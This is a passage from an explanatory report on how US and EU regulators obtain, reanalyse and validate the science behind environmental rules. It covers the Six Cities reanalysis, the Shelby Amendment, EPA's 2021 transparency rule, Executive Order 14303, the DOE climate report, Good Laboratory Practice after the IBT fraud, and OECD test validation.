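But deleting the names would not have protected the participants. The Portage group included people from the nearby villages of Wyocena and Pardeeville, according to the later follow-up, *Chronic Exposure to Fine Particles and Mortality*. In a village, a person's date of death, age and sex are often enough to find them in the local newspaper's death notices, and the same row of data would then reveal their smoking habits and illnesses. Harvard could have blurred the dates or removed the places, but analysts need the dates to calculate survival and the places to know how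 much pollution each person breathed.

### The reanalysis

EPA, Congress and industry asked the Health Effects Institute to reassess the evidence, according to the engine-emissions site DieselNet. EPA and the motor industry jointly fund the institute, a non-profit research organisation, so neither side could easily dismiss it as favouring the other. It chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa, who had not worked on either study. Harvard and the American Cancer Society let the team use individual records on condition that it kept them confidential. The institute published the results in 2000, three years after EPA set the limits.

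The team began with an audit. For the Six Cities study, auditors compared a sample of the original questionnaires and death certificates with the electronic file the Harvard researchers had analysed. Of 249 questionnaires, 14 disagreed with the file about exposure to dust at work and 15 about exposure to fumes. Of 250 deaths, two had the wrong date and two the wrong cause. The auditors also found a programming error that had ended the follow-up too early for some people in two of the cities, which lost about 1% of the total observation time. *Retrospective Data Quality Audits of the Harvard Six Cities and American Cancer Society Studies*, a journal article by Hoover, Foliart and colleagues (2003), later described the audits.

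None of these mistakes made much difference. The team's ratio was 1.28 for the Six Cities study, compared with the original 1.26, and 1.18 for the American Cancer Society study, compared with the original 1.17. This was good evidence that the original researchers had not invented their numbers or made serious errors in the calculation.

The team then analysed the same data in other ways. *Non-Chemical Stressors and Cumulative Risk Assessment* reports that the team tested income, poverty and unemployment in each city and found that none of them explained the American Cancer Society result. But the risk was larger among people with less education. In the American Cancer Society data, the association with fine particles also shrank considerably when the team accounted for sulfur dioxide, a gas that often comes from the same chimneys. Polluted air still seemed to shorten lives, but it was less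 clear how much of the harm came from the particles, which EPA had decided to limit.

No reanalysis could have settled that, because the team had only the original data. New evidence had to come from longer follow-up and from other populations. *Long-term particulate matter exposure and mortality* compares later results from the two studies. For an extra 10 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre, deaths were 16% higher in the Six Cities study and 6% higher in the American Cancer Society study. Both studies found an association between fine particles and more deaths, but an agency that used the first figure would predict more than twice as much benefit from a stricter limit as one that used the second.

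More recent studies are far larger. *Assessing Adverse Health Effects of Long-Term Exposure to Low Levels*, a review of research that the Health Effects Institute funded, covers groups of 7 million to 69 million people, and the researchers have made some of the data public. A few epidemiologists still deny that fine particles cause early deaths, but they would now have to explain much more evidence than two studies from the 1990s.

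### What did the Shelby Amendment open up?

Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can ask an agency for its records, but the Supreme Court held in 1980 that data held by a university with a federal grant are not agency records. In October 1998, before the reanalysis was finished, Senator Richard Shelby of Alabama added two sentences to a spending act to change this. The act required OMB to make funding agencies ensure that "all data produced under an award" would be available to the public through freedom-of-information requests (OMB 1999).

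Many scientists were alarmed. At a National Academies workshop, Dr Korn argued that Americans place a very high value on medical privacy, which conflicts with unlimited access to research data.

OMB had to carry out the amendment but read it narrowly. A requester can obtain only data related to published findings that the government used in developing an action with the force of law. CancerNetwork's *OMB Restricts Access to Federally Funded Research Data* notes that findings count as published if they appear in a peer-reviewed journal or if an agency officially cites them to support such an action. The requester may have to pay a reasonable fee. OMB also excluded trade secrets, drafts, laboratory samples and medical information whose release would clearly invade someone's privacy.

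The last exclusion would have protected most of what the protesters wanted from Harvard from disclosure. The Center for Regulatory Effectiveness, which supports wider access, complained about OMB's "overly restrictive interpretation" in *Increase the scope of OMB's Data Access Guidelines*. OMB's reading is much narrower than "all data", although a literal reading would have let anyone demand the laboratory notes from every federally funded project.

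The amendment also covers only research funded by federal grants to universities, hospitals and other non-profit organisations. In the solvent example, if such a grant paid for the rat study, the manufacturer could ask for the toxicologist's spreadsheet once EPA had used the study to set a limit. But people with contaminated wells could not use the amendment to see the same spreadsheet if the manufacturer had paid for the study.

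### Does EPA have to obtain the data itself?

Trade associations and several states sued over EPA's 1997 air limits. They argued, among other things, that the agency had denied the public essential procedural rights by not obtaining and publishing the data behind certain key studies.

In *American Trucking Associations, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2002), the D.C. Circuit held that EPA could rely on published studies without making their raw data public. The Clean Air Act requires EPA to publish the data and documents on which a proposed rule relies, but the court reasoned that EPA had relied on the studies themselves and not on their raw data. The challengers did not claim that they had been unable to obtain the studies or that the journals had reviewed them improperly.

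The judges also agreed with EPA that a general duty to obtain and publish underlying data "would be impractical and unnecessary". Researchers often own their data or have promised participants confidentiality. If EPA could use only studies whose raw data it had analysed independently, it would have to ignore a lot of plainly relevant science.

The ruling concerned one statute, but its reasoning would apply to most agencies. It also gives an agency that would rather not have outsiders examine a study's underlying data a reason not to ask for them. EPA's lawyer told the court that on the few occasions when the agency had asked a researcher for such data, it had put them in the rulemaking record.

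### The "secret science" bills

Opponents of the ruling went back to Congress. The House of Representatives passed the Secret Science Reform Act in 2014 and again in 2015, and a similar bill called the HONEST Act in 2017. The Senate passed none of them. The first two would have prohibited EPA from issuing rules or taking various other actions unless the science behind them was public in enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the results. The 2017 version would have let EPA withhold personal and commercial details from the public and show them only to people who signed a confidentiality agreement.

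Besides privacy, cost was a serious objection. The Congressional Budget Office expected the 2015 bill to cost EPA about $250 million a year at first, even if the agency roughly halved the number of studies it used. EPA could have avoided the expense by using even fewer studies, but that would have been unlikely to improve its decisions.

EPA then tried to do something similar by regulation. Its April 2018 proposal would have required public data for the studies behind its policies. Williams's *Proposed EPA “Transparency” Rule Criticized* reports that critics at a public hearing expected it to severely weaken health protections. In 2019, the editors of six major journals or journal families warned that EPA might have to disregard older research on subjects such as air quality and asthma. The Scientist's *EPA Plans Modifications to Controversial Transparency Proposal* quotes them as saying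 "That would be a catastrophe". S&P Global explains that a revised version in March 2020 allowed studies with restricted data if outsiders could get access under controlled conditions. The revision also extended the proposal to studies of any age.

### How the 2021 rule worked

The final version, EPA's *Strengthening Transparency in Pivotal Science Underlying Significant Regulatory Actions* (2021), took effect on 6 January 2021, two weeks before the end of President Trump's first term. It was considerably milder than the bills. It applied to dose-response data used in significant regulations and influential scientific information. These data show how harm to people or animals varies with the amount of a substance they are exposed to.

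EPA would first choose its evidence based on factors such as quality and relevance. It would then identify the "pivotal" studies, meaning the dose-response studies that determined a rule's requirements or calculations. In the solvent example, the rat study would be pivotal if EPA used its harmless dose as the starting point for the limit, but a paper that only described how the solvent affects the liver would not be.

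EPA would then ask whether independent experts could reanalyse the data. It would give "greater consideration" to a pivotal study if its data were public, or confidential but available to outsiders under restricted access. Otherwise it would give the study "lesser consideration", and would have to name it and briefly explain why. The rule didn't specify how much less, but it listed nine factors for EPA to weigh, including the study's quality, how far other evidence supported it and how much the conclusion depended on it.

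The head of EPA, called the Administrator, could exempt a study from the discount for any of five reasons:

- technical or other barriers made it infeasible to share the data
- the researchers had completed or updated the data before 6 January 2021
- disclosure would conflict with laws on privacy, confidentiality, business information or national security
- a third party had already validated the study by reanalysing its data
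- the factors used to weigh the study justified full consideration

The Six Cities study qualified for an exemption on at least the second and fourth grounds, so the critics' usual claim that the rule would throw it out was too strong. Andrew Wheeler, the EPA Administrator who signed the rule, told The Washington Times (2021) that the agency could get independent validation and still protect personal information.

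The critics' more careful objection is stronger. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *The Downfall of the "Secret Science" Rule* argues that EPA would have had to do extra work to use studies whose data were not public, and that each exemption would have given opponents something to challenge in court. The rule said the Administrator "may" grant an exemption, so a political appointee who disliked a study's conclusion could decline to grant one. EPA's *Fact Sheet Strengthening Transparency in Pivotal Science Underlying Significant Regulatory Actions* (2021) says that the rule did not require EPA or anyone else to set up a way of sharing data. EPA did have to make reasonable efforts to explore possible arrangements. A university with confidential records could still have been penalized for not offering restricted access when no institution existed through which to offer it.

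### Why did a court strike it down so quickly?

The rule lasted less than four weeks because of the legal authority EPA chose for it. EPA relied on an old law that lets department heads run their own offices, which covers matters such as staff conduct and record-keeping, rather than on the Clean Air Act or any other environmental statute. EPA argued that the rule was purely an internal procedure because it imposed no duty on anyone outside the agency.

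Three environmental groups sued in Montana. On 27 January Chief Judge Brian Morris held that the rule was substantive because it limited EPA's discretion by determining how the agency must weigh scientific evidence in future rules. The rule therefore could not take effect immediately. The decision also undermined the rule's only legal basis, the housekeeping law, which doesn't authorise substantive rules.

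By then President Biden had taken office and ordered EPA to reconsider the rule. The agency asked the court to cancel it, and the environmental groups did not object. The judge agreed on 1 February (U.S. District Court for the District of Montana, *Environmental Defense Fund v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency*, 2021). In May EPA (2021) removed the rule's text from its regulations.

The court did not decide whether giving less weight to a study with closed data is sensible, or whether an environmental statute might allow it, so a later administration could try again under a different law. So far the second Trump administration has taken a softer approach to data. Under Executive Order 14303 of 2025, agencies must publish the data behind influential science if they have them and if doing so is lawful and practical.

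EPA has also reduced the influence of the air pollution studies. In January 2026 it stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone because it considered its past estimates too uncertain, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026). In May its Administrator, Lee Zeldin, told Congress that the agency was developing a more precise method, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Crafting New Way to Tally Health Benefit Costs, Zeldin Says* (2026).

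### Public data or restricted access?

The case for open data is strong when the data describe rats, rocks or water samples. When data are public, anyone can look for errors, including people neither the author nor the agency would have chosen. Researchers who expect strangers to read their spreadsheets probably also take more care over them. Carlisle's experience with clinical trials suggests that readers who see only summary tables can miss a lot. There seems little reason for a federal rule to depend on a rat study whose author won't share the measurements.

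Data from studies of people are harder to make public, because the most useful details are often the ones that identify participants. Regulators also need these studies most, because researchers can't replace them with experiments on people. If EPA gives them less weight because their data are confidential, it may have to rely on animal studies instead. This would not consistently favour industry, since some confidential studies find that a chemical is harmless.

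Public access to data is also a poor guide to whether a study is right. A spreadsheet may be online for years without anyone opening it. Krewski's team, by contrast, traced the Six Cities data back to paper questionnaires and death certificates, which a public download would not have included. It makes more sense to ask whether competent outsiders have checked a study and what they found.

Restricted access therefore seems the best arrangement for important studies of people, but the 2000 reanalysis worked because of conditions that are easy to leave out. The outside team had access to individual records and was free to try different methods, and an organisation funded by both sides chose it. If the original authors can pick a friendly team or veto its publications, restricted access is of little benefit to the public. One reanalysis may also not be enough if critics have a serious alternative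 method that the team did not try.

A reanalysis like this is also slow. An agency could not arrange one for every study it cites, and it should not postpone protection for years while it waits. The 2021 rule's idea of a pivotal study would help identify the few studies that are worth the expense. For those studies, an agency could pay an independent body to run the robustness checks that OMB's guidelines require for undisclosed data, rather than run them itself, preferably before it issues its rule.

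Future studies can avoid some of the difficulty by using records that a third party holds. Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, lets qualified researchers apply for its data under privacy conditions. A rival team can apply to the government for the same records without the first team's cooperation.

### The European Union publishes the industry's studies

European law has concentrated on companies that want permission to sell a product. Before a company can sell a pesticide or a genetically modified food in the European Union, it has to show that the product is safe, mostly with studies it has paid for. Outsiders often could not read these studies in full. In 2017, more than a million people signed a petition to ban glyphosate and change how the EU assesses pesticides. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses these risks, had twice decided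 to withhold glyphosate studies, and the EU's General Court annulled both decisions in March 2019.

Regulation 2019/1381, which has applied since March 2021, makes publication the normal practice. EFSA publishes the studies and data supporting an application online once the application is considered valid, and asks the public whether other relevant evidence exists. A company can ask EFSA to withhold certain items, such as details of a manufacturing process, but must show that disclosure could significantly harm its interests. Publication doesn't let a competitor use a study to get its own product approved.

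Companies and laboratories must also notify EFSA of the studies they commission to support an application. If a company leaves out a notified study, or submits one it never notified EFSA about, EFSA will not treat the application as valid unless the company has a good reason. This makes it harder to hide an unfavourable result, which would not appear in published data from the favourable studies.

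In exceptional cases of serious controversy or conflicting results, the regulation allows the European Commission to ask EFSA to commission a verification study, at the EU's expense, to check evidence used in a risk assessment. The Commission is not required to ask, so a company's critics cannot count on getting such a study.

A European company that withholds a required study can't get its product approved. Under the 2021 EPA rule, by contrast, regulators could have given less weight to a university's evidence of harm because it kept participants' records confidential, and the public might have ended up with a weaker limit. Europe's task is easier, though, because a company owns the studies it commissions and most of them involve animals. EFSA also considers university studies of human populations, but the regulation doesn't require the researchers to publish anyone's medical records.

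## What does the 2025 order on gold standard science require, and who enforces it?

Executive Order 14303, which President Donald Trump signed on 23 May 2025, sets the newest general US rules for how federal agencies produce, use and publish science. An executive order can't change a statute, so EPA must still meet the Safe Drinking Water Act's requirements when it sets a limit for the solvent.

Trump justifies the order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, by citing falsified research and cases in which agencies misused evidence. In one case, the National Marine Fisheries Service relied on a worst-case forecast for the North Atlantic right whale that it thought was "very likely" wrong. Trump argues that the resulting restrictions could have destroyed Maine's lobster fishery. The example supports his complaint, but the D.C. Circuit had already overturned the agency's opinion under existing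 law, so correcting this mistake did not require a new order.

### The nine tenets

The order defines gold standard science as science that meets nine conditions, or tenets. In June 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) issued guidance on what each tenet requires of agencies.

| Tenet | Examples of what agencies should do |
|---|---|
| Reproducible | Require clear protocols and adequate sample sizes; encourage researchers to deposit raw data and code |
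| Transparent | Publish raw data when feasible and lawful; require data-sharing plans from grant applicants |
| Communicative of error and uncertainty | Report error margins; discourage claims that go well beyond the data |
| Collaborative and interdisciplinary | Bring in experts from other divisions or agencies |
| Skeptical of its findings and assumptions | Fund replication studies; support studies that teams with rival hypotheses design together |
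| Structured for falsifiability of hypotheses | Favour hypotheses that evidence could disprove; promote the registration of study plans in advance |
| Subject to unbiased peer review | Award grants through independent review by experts with varied viewpoints |
| Accepting of negative results as positive outcomes | Expect funded projects to report results that don't support the hypothesis |
| Without conflicts of interest | Require researchers, reviewers and officials to disclose their interests |

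Most of this list concerns how agencies fund and conduct research. The peer review tenet, for example, deals with grant proposals and with manuscripts from federally funded projects. EPA would still have to consult OMB's Peer Review Bulletin to find out who may review its solvent assessment.

OSTP also defines "reproducibility" unusually, as independent researchers reaching consistent results through several different methods. It uses "replicability" for repeating a study with the same methods. Neither term clearly covers reanalyzing a study's original data, so an agency could report progress on both without anyone having rechecked a calculation.

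### Data, models and unlikely scenarios

The order's most concrete rule requires agencies to publish the data and analyses behind influential scientific information, along with the models they used to generate it and the source code for those models. The rule covers only material "within the agency's possession" and applies only as far as practicable. Agencies must still protect personal data, confidential business information and national security, and they don't have to reveal the risk models they use to choose enforcement targets.

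For the solvent, EPA would have to publish the equation its staff fitted to the rat data and the code that ran it. If EPA had never asked the toxicologist for the spreadsheet, it would have no spreadsheet to publish. EPA has been free not to ask since the D.C. Circuit's 2002 ruling. The order therefore does more to make public an agency's own calculations than the studies behind them. It also makes models harder to withhold, because staff who want to keep one secret as part of internal deliberations now need written permission from the agency head, who must notify OSTP first. Whether the source-code duty extends to an AI model that an agency rents from a vendor is a separate question.

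Staff must also document uncertainties, including how an uncertain input affects a model's final result, and must be open about how likely their assumptions are. They should rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" assumptions only if the law requires it or the assumptions are "otherwise pertinent" to the action. The order defines neither phrase, so its text would support either side if a solvent manufacturer argued that dividing the harmless dose by 10 twice is overly precautionary and EPA replied that protecting infants makes that assumption pertinent.

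The order requires agencies to use a "weight of scientific evidence" approach, in which they judge each piece of evidence by its quality and relevance and then openly combine the evidence. The factors include study design, fitness for purpose, replicability, peer review, and the transparency and reliability of the data. Unlike the 2021 EPA rule, the order does not automatically give less weight to studies with closed data, but an agency could cite data transparency as a reason to do so.

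Agencies must also review their actions from the Biden administration (20 January 2021 to 20 January 2025), including regulations and scientific evaluations, and bring them into line with the order. The order requires no such review of work from the first Trump administration, although bad science from that period is just as harmful.

An agency head can, for good cause, ask OMB to waive any of the order's requirements. The agency head also decides whether the order applies to military, foreign and security matters.

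### Who decides whether someone has broken the rules?

If a colleague complains that an EPA scientist's solvent assessment rests on an overly precautionary assumption, the complaint goes into an internal process run by a "senior appointee", whom the head of EPA selects. The appointee must be someone the president appointed, someone acting in such a post, or a non-career member of the Senior Executive Service, the top rank of federal managers.

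The process must include a way to correct the assessment if there was a violation. If the conduct also broke EPA's own policies, the appointee can refer the scientist for discipline. The order lets the appointee consult scientific experts when setting up the process, but it doesn't require an expert to judge the complaint and provides no appeal.

Unless a law requires otherwise, this is the only way to deal with an alleged violation, and the order creates no right enforceable in court. The manufacturer could still file a request for correction under the Information Quality Act, or sue over the final limit under the drinking-water statute. But if the head of EPA ignored the order, only someone the head of EPA had chosen would be responsible for investigating.

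### Is this a route to political control?

Many agencies have scientific integrity policies meant to stop officials from altering or suppressing research for political reasons. The order restored the versions in force on 19 January 2021 until agencies write new ones. EPA returned to its 2012 policy, according to STM's *Agencies start to release ‘Gold Standard Science’ approaches*.

In *A Not So Happy Anniversary*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, Barbati-Dajches (2026) argues that the order has weakened protection against the interference it claims to prevent. Complaints used to be handled by scientific integrity officers, career officials whose jobs did not depend on who was president. Political appointees can now run the process. The National Science Foundation's restored policy mentions nobody responsible for enforcement, and the Department of Transportation,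 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) have removed their policies from the web pages that hosted them. PEER's *Trump’s Scientific “Gold Standard” Sets Absurdly Low Bar* (2025) adds that OSTP's guidance sets no limits on the political suppression of results.

Some of the criticism of the order is overstated. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Under President Trump’s Direction, Scientific Protections Are Disappearing at Record Speed* warns that appointees can reclassify inconvenient research as misconduct. The order defines misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and excludes honest error and differences of opinion. Falsification includes omitting data in a way that misrepresents the research, which an appointee could interpret broadly, but it would take a very broad interpretation to cover an unwelcome result.

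There is better evidence that agencies have used the phrase "gold standard science" to defend decisions they wanted to make anyway. *A Year in, the Trump Administration is Exercising “Gold Standard” Suppression* (Gehrke and Pacenza, 2026) describes several cases. In June 2025 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration closed its public website on climate science and cited the order, without explaining which tenet the site had violated. In March 2026 EPA invoked gold standard science when it proposed weaker rules for ethylene oxide, a toxic gas. According to Gehrke and Pacenza, the newer studies suggesting the gas is less dangerous came from industry consultants and were partly funded by a chemical trade association. EPA also cited the peer review of an earlier formaldehyde assessment as grounds for a new risk calculation, but said the new calculation needed no peer review. If that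 account is right, EPA held the earlier assessment to a stricter standard than the new calculation. However, none of these cases involves a senior appointee ruling on a complaint, so they reveal little about the formal process.

The administration responds that politics had already corrupted federal science. Trump's main example is the Covid-19 guidance on reopening schools, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) issued with edits from a teachers' union. The order also tells agencies to consider dissenting views and to protect employees who raise them. OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, told a House committee in July 2026 that the office encourages agencies to build the tenets into their grantmaking, according to AERA's *OSTP Releases “Science: A New Golden Age” Report*. In NIH's *Leading in Gold Standard Science* (2025), the agency's director, Jay Bhattacharya, describes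 gold standard science as "embedded in everything we do".

Trump has a point that career staff can also let outside interests shape their work, but that is a poor reason to give the complaints process to an appointee, who depends more on the current leadership than a career official does. A panel from outside the agency would have addressed both concerns. The Scientific Integrity Act, which Senator Brian Schatz has introduced, would instead put protections against political interference into law.

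Seven members of a National Academies council on research integrity, writing as individuals, were more sympathetic to the tenets but more worried about how agencies would apply them. In *A Response to OSTP Agency Guidance for Implementing Gold Standard Science*, Lupia, Goodman and colleagues (2025) note that the studies linking smoking to lung cancer might not each have met every tenet, though together they do. An agency that used the tenets as a checklist for single studies could have rejected the evidence one paper at a time. Lupia and colleagues recommend applying the tenets mainly to findings on which different kinds of good study converge. The order's weight of evidence rule is compatible with this because it requires agencies to combine studies before reaching a judgement.

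They also want critics of a scientific claim to meet the same standards as its authors. Otherwise, they write, there are "double standards and not gold standards". This matters for regulation because casting doubt on a study is usually much easier than conducting a better one. Their suggestions include spot checks of published results and rewards for people who find errors. Both come closer to independent validation than most of OSTP's guidance does.

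### What have agencies done?

OSTP asked agencies for a plan by 22 August 2025 and for annual reports from September 2026. It also asked them to explore AI tools that could check research protocols, quantify uncertainty, detect bias in peer review and manage disclosures of conflicts of interest. OSTP's reason was that automation could improve efficiency by reducing paperwork. The guidance doesn't require agencies to test these tools before relying on them, even though its subject is rigorous evidence.

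EPA's first report, *Implementation of Gold Standard Science* (January 2026), mostly describes existing practice, including data standards from 2007 and a public access plan from 2016. A second report, also called *Implementation of Gold Standard Science* (2026), covers the six months to 31 January 2026. EPA was still developing staff training and ways to measure whether implementation was working. The achievements it lists include renewing the charters of three scientific advisory committees and naming new peer review coordinators after a reorganisation. EPA also uses AI to prioritise scientific literature for its reviews, so AI already influences which studies its staff read first.

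One item on EPA's list is its September 2025 proposal to add the order's definition of weight of scientific evidence to its regulations on chemical risk evaluations. Nobody can sue EPA for breaking the order, but a final regulation would bind the agency, and a company or an environmental group could argue in court that EPA had violated it.

EPA's reorganisation of its research may matter more than any of the order's tenets. Graham (2026) reports in *EPA's research efforts are swayed by administration priorities, official says* that the agency has replaced its formerly independent research office with a unit inside the Administrator's office. Gehrke and Pacenza say the new unit has roughly 1,200 fewer staff than the old office, and quote an EPA memo requiring its projects to have the support of "appropriate political leadership". EPA presents the change as a way to direct research towards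 the needs of its rule-writers. That may make the research more useful, but it also gives people who want a particular rule more say over which questions scientists investigate.

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has done more that directly concerns validation. HHS (2026) reports that NIH, which it oversees, has launched a programme to pay for independent replication of important research. HHS also updated its integrity policy in 2026 to support sharing data and code publicly, registering study plans and reporting negative results. Its agencies are adopting AI quickly. CDC is developing AI tools to review the quality of scientific documents, and NIH staff can use a system that summarises literature and drafts research documents. Guidelines on acceptable uses of generative AI in research were still being prepared.

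### The Energy Department's climate report

An early and difficult case for the order concerned climate science. In 2009 EPA had formally found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, and this "endangerment finding" was the legal basis for its limits on vehicle emissions. In 2025 the new administration wanted to repeal it. Energy Secretary Chris Wright picked five scientists known for doubting mainstream climate science to assess the evidence, and called them the Climate Working Group. They delivered a draft on 27 May, four days after Trump signed the order.

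The department put the final version online on 29 July and then invited public comment, according to a letter from a coalition of states and local governments. On the same day, EPA's Administrator signed the proposal to repeal the finding. The proposal included a scientific argument as an alternative to its legal ones, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that this argument relied heavily on the May draft.

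Federal employees reviewed and commented on the report, but the department withheld their names until a judge ordered it to disclose them in January 2026. The department's career scientists were among the report's critics, according to E&E News' *EPA yanks attacks on climate science from endangerment repeal*. The employees' review was not the outside peer review that OMB's Bulletin normally requires for a highly influential assessment. The report seems to qualify as one because it challenged the basis for national vehicle standards.

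After the report's release, Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist at Texas A&M University, led 85 colleagues in a review that found it "not scientifically credible". In Inside Climate News' *Trump Administration Dropped Controversial Climate Report*, Dessler criticises the lack of peer review and the omission of contrary research. Kristie Ebi, an epidemiologist whose work the report cites, adds that it mentioned her finding that some crops grow faster with more carbon dioxide but left out the finding that wheat and rice become less nutritious. The National Academies concluded in a separate assessment that the evidence of harm had grown stronger since 2009, according to E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback*. The department said it aimed to "provide clarity and balance", and the order does encourage dissenting views, but five people chosen for their dissent could hardly provide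 balance by themselves.

Two advocacy groups, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, sued over how Wright had set up the climate working group. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires openness from outside groups that advise the government. E&E News' *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group* reports that the government eventually stopped contesting the merits of the claim against the Energy Department. On 30 January 2026 Judge William Young declared that the Act applied to the working group, but he did not rule on the science. The Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright* records that he considered the release of the working group's records a sufficient remedy for its secrecy, and that he dismissed EPA from the case because he saw no persuasive evidence that anyone outside the Energy Department had broken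 the Act.

When EPA finalised the repeal in February 2026, it stated in a footnote to its *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) that it "is not relying" on either version of the report for any part of the decision. It gave two reasons: commenters had raised concerns about the draft, and its new reading of the Clean Air Act made the scientific dispute irrelevant. Dessler thinks EPA dropped the report because it could not have defended it in court, and both explanations may be true.

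EPA did not submit the proposal to its Science Advisory Board, and argued that the law didn't require it to. It also treated the National Academies' assessment as irrelevant to a question of statutory interpretation. Yet one of its grounds for the repeal depends on a climate model, which it used to calculate that eliminating all greenhouse gas emissions from US vehicles would reduce warming by about 0.037°C by 2100. EPA concluded that regulating those emissions was futile. Even if the model is sound, people still have to judge how small a reduction is too small to matter.

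Through a lawsuit under a 1972 law, critics learned how the group had worked, and they challenged its science through ordinary public comment. Wright had chosen the report's authors, and under the order, a complaint that the report broke the rules on uncertainty or weight of evidence would have gone to an appointee he also chose.

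## How are laboratory studies and test methods checked before regulators accept them?

Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) is a set of rules for the safety studies that companies submit to regulators. Unlike most data-quality rules, which apply once a study is finished, GLP applies while the study is under way. It is the oldest independence rule in the field, and regulators introduced it after a fraud.

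### Industrial Bio-Test

In the 1970s, Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT) was the largest private laboratory in the United States. *Ashamed to Put My Name to It* (2023), a history of the IBT case, reports that IBT conducted about 22,000 toxicology studies for companies, 35% to 40% of all tests done in private laboratories.

In 1976, FDA inspectors on a routine visit found that IBT's reports on pesticides did not match its raw data. EPA then ordered an audit of every IBT study that supported a pesticide's registration. Monsanto was an IBT customer, and its *Testing fraud* (2005) says that the audit found some of the studies on its weedkiller Roundup invalid and that the company repeated them all. Common Dreams' *“Poison Papers” Snapshot* (2017), an article highly critical of EPA, cites the transcript of a meeting at which the agency accepted that over 80% of IBT's test results were invalid.

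Courts later convicted employees of both IBT and Monsanto. FDA surveyed other laboratories and found similar problems, according to RQA's *USA Population Safety at Risk*, a training page on the history of GLP. FDA's GLP rules took effect in June 1979, and EPA (1983) announced its own for pesticides and industrial chemicals four years later.

### What does GLP require?

EPA's pesticide rule, which the University of Georgia's *Quality Assurance* page reproduces, covers studies meant to support an application to research or sell a pesticide. A similar rule covers tests that EPA requires for industrial chemicals. If the manufacturer of the solvent in the drinking-water example had to test it on rats, the laboratory would have to do four main things.

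For a study in rats, the laboratory would appoint a study director, one scientist with overall responsibility for the work and the report. Before the study began, the director would approve a written protocol stating its purpose, the doses, the number of animals and the planned statistics. Technicians would sign and date each measurement, and anyone who corrected an entry would have to leave the original legible and give a reason. The laboratory would archive the raw data so that an inspector could trace a figure in the report back to a particular rat.

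The fourth requirement is a quality assurance unit, whose members must be entirely separate from the people directing and conducting the study under inspection. They inspect work in progress, report problems to the laboratory's management, and confirm that the final report matches the raw data, a check IBT's reports would have failed.

The unit's independence is limited because it usually works for the laboratory, which works for a company that wants its product to pass. Government inspections provide some protection, and EPA can refuse to rely on data from a laboratory that won't let inspectors in. Even so, fraud has continued under GLP. In the early 1990s, investigators found that Craven Laboratories in Texas had falsified tests of pesticide residues on crops.

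### Should regulators prefer GLP studies?

GLP requires a laboratory to have a protocol and follow it, but doesn't require anyone to judge whether the protocol can answer the study's question. A study of the solvent could comply fully and still use too few rats to detect a rare cancer, or never examine the organ that the solvent damages.

This became a serious dispute over bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics and the linings of food cans that can mimic the hormone oestrogen. In 2009 a group of scientists led by John Peterson Myers objected that FDA and EFSA, the EU's food safety authority, had given two industry-funded GLP studies much more weight than a large number of publicly funded studies that did not follow GLP, many of which had found harm at low doses. Myers's group argued that one of the industry studies used a strain of rat that is unusually insensitive to oestrogen. If so,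 that study was unlikely to find harm, however good its records were.

Scientists from the chemical industry defended GLP because it gives regulators records they can audit. Industry studies also tend to use more animals and more doses than university studies, which often explore a new effect in a small group of animals. These are advantages, but a preference for GLP also favours laboratories that can afford to comply. Few university laboratories have a quality assurance unit, so a regulator that insisted on GLP would exclude most research by people with no product to sell.

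It seems best to treat compliance with Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) as evidence that a study's records are honest and complete, and to judge the study's design separately. EPA's pesticide rule allows for this, because applicants can submit a study that did not follow GLP if they describe how it differed. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) has also moved away from its earlier position. In 2023 it cut its safe daily intake for bisphenol A by a factor of 20,000, mainly because of a university study of immune cells in mice. Germany's risk assessment agency disagreed with the new figure, so regulators still disagree about which studies to trust.

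### How does a new test method gain acceptance?

GLP also does not cover whether the test itself works. A laboratory can carry out a skin test flawlessly even if the test does not predict what happens to human skin. Checking the method is a separate task, and most countries with large chemical industries follow the same guidance for this.

That guidance comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which has 38 member countries. If a laboratory in one of them follows an OECD test guideline and GLP, regulators in the others generally have to accept its data. The OECD's *Guidance Document on the Validation and International Acceptance* (2005) sets out how a method qualifies for a test guideline. The method has to be reliable, meaning that different laboratories get the same results over time when they follow the same protocol. It also has to be relevant, meaning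 that it correctly measures or predicts the effect of concern. A test that gave a "harmless" result for every chemical would be reliable but not relevant, because it couldn't identify the harmful ones.

The developer first writes a detailed protocol, including the rule for turning a measurement into a "yes" or "no", and shows that the test gives consistent results in one laboratory. Other laboratories then try the test in what toxicologists call a ring trial. Three or four laboratories are often enough. The organisers choose chemicals whose effects are already known, including strong, weak and harmless ones, and send each laboratory samples from the same batch.

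The samples normally carry only a code, so that technicians' expectations about a chemical's toxicity can't influence how they read the result. Because some of the chemicals may be dangerous, each laboratory can also receive the safety information in sealed envelopes. Staff open an envelope only in an emergency, and must explain in writing why they did.

The OECD prefers an independent statistician to analyse the results. The organisers may adjust the yes-or-no rule after seeing the data if they justify and document the change. This is a weakness because a rule adjusted to fit one set of chemicals will probably work less well on the next set.

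Finally, a panel of experts reviews the whole study. The panel normally consists of scientists who took no part in developing or validating the method and who won't gain financially or professionally from the outcome. The OECD also accepts reviewers with a declared interest if the panel as a whole is balanced. The panel should have access to all the supporting data, and its report should describe any dissenting views.

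Few of the older animal tests went through all these checks. Regulators accepted many of them because laboratories had used them for years, and regulators now judge new methods against them. In *A framework for establishing scientific confidence in new approach methodologies*, van der Zalm, Barroso and colleagues (2022) complain that regulators often assumed the animal tests were reproducible and relevant to humans. "New approach methodologies" are methods that avoid animals, such as tests on human cells. The lead author works for an animal-welfare group, but the others include staff of EPA, the European Commission and OECD.

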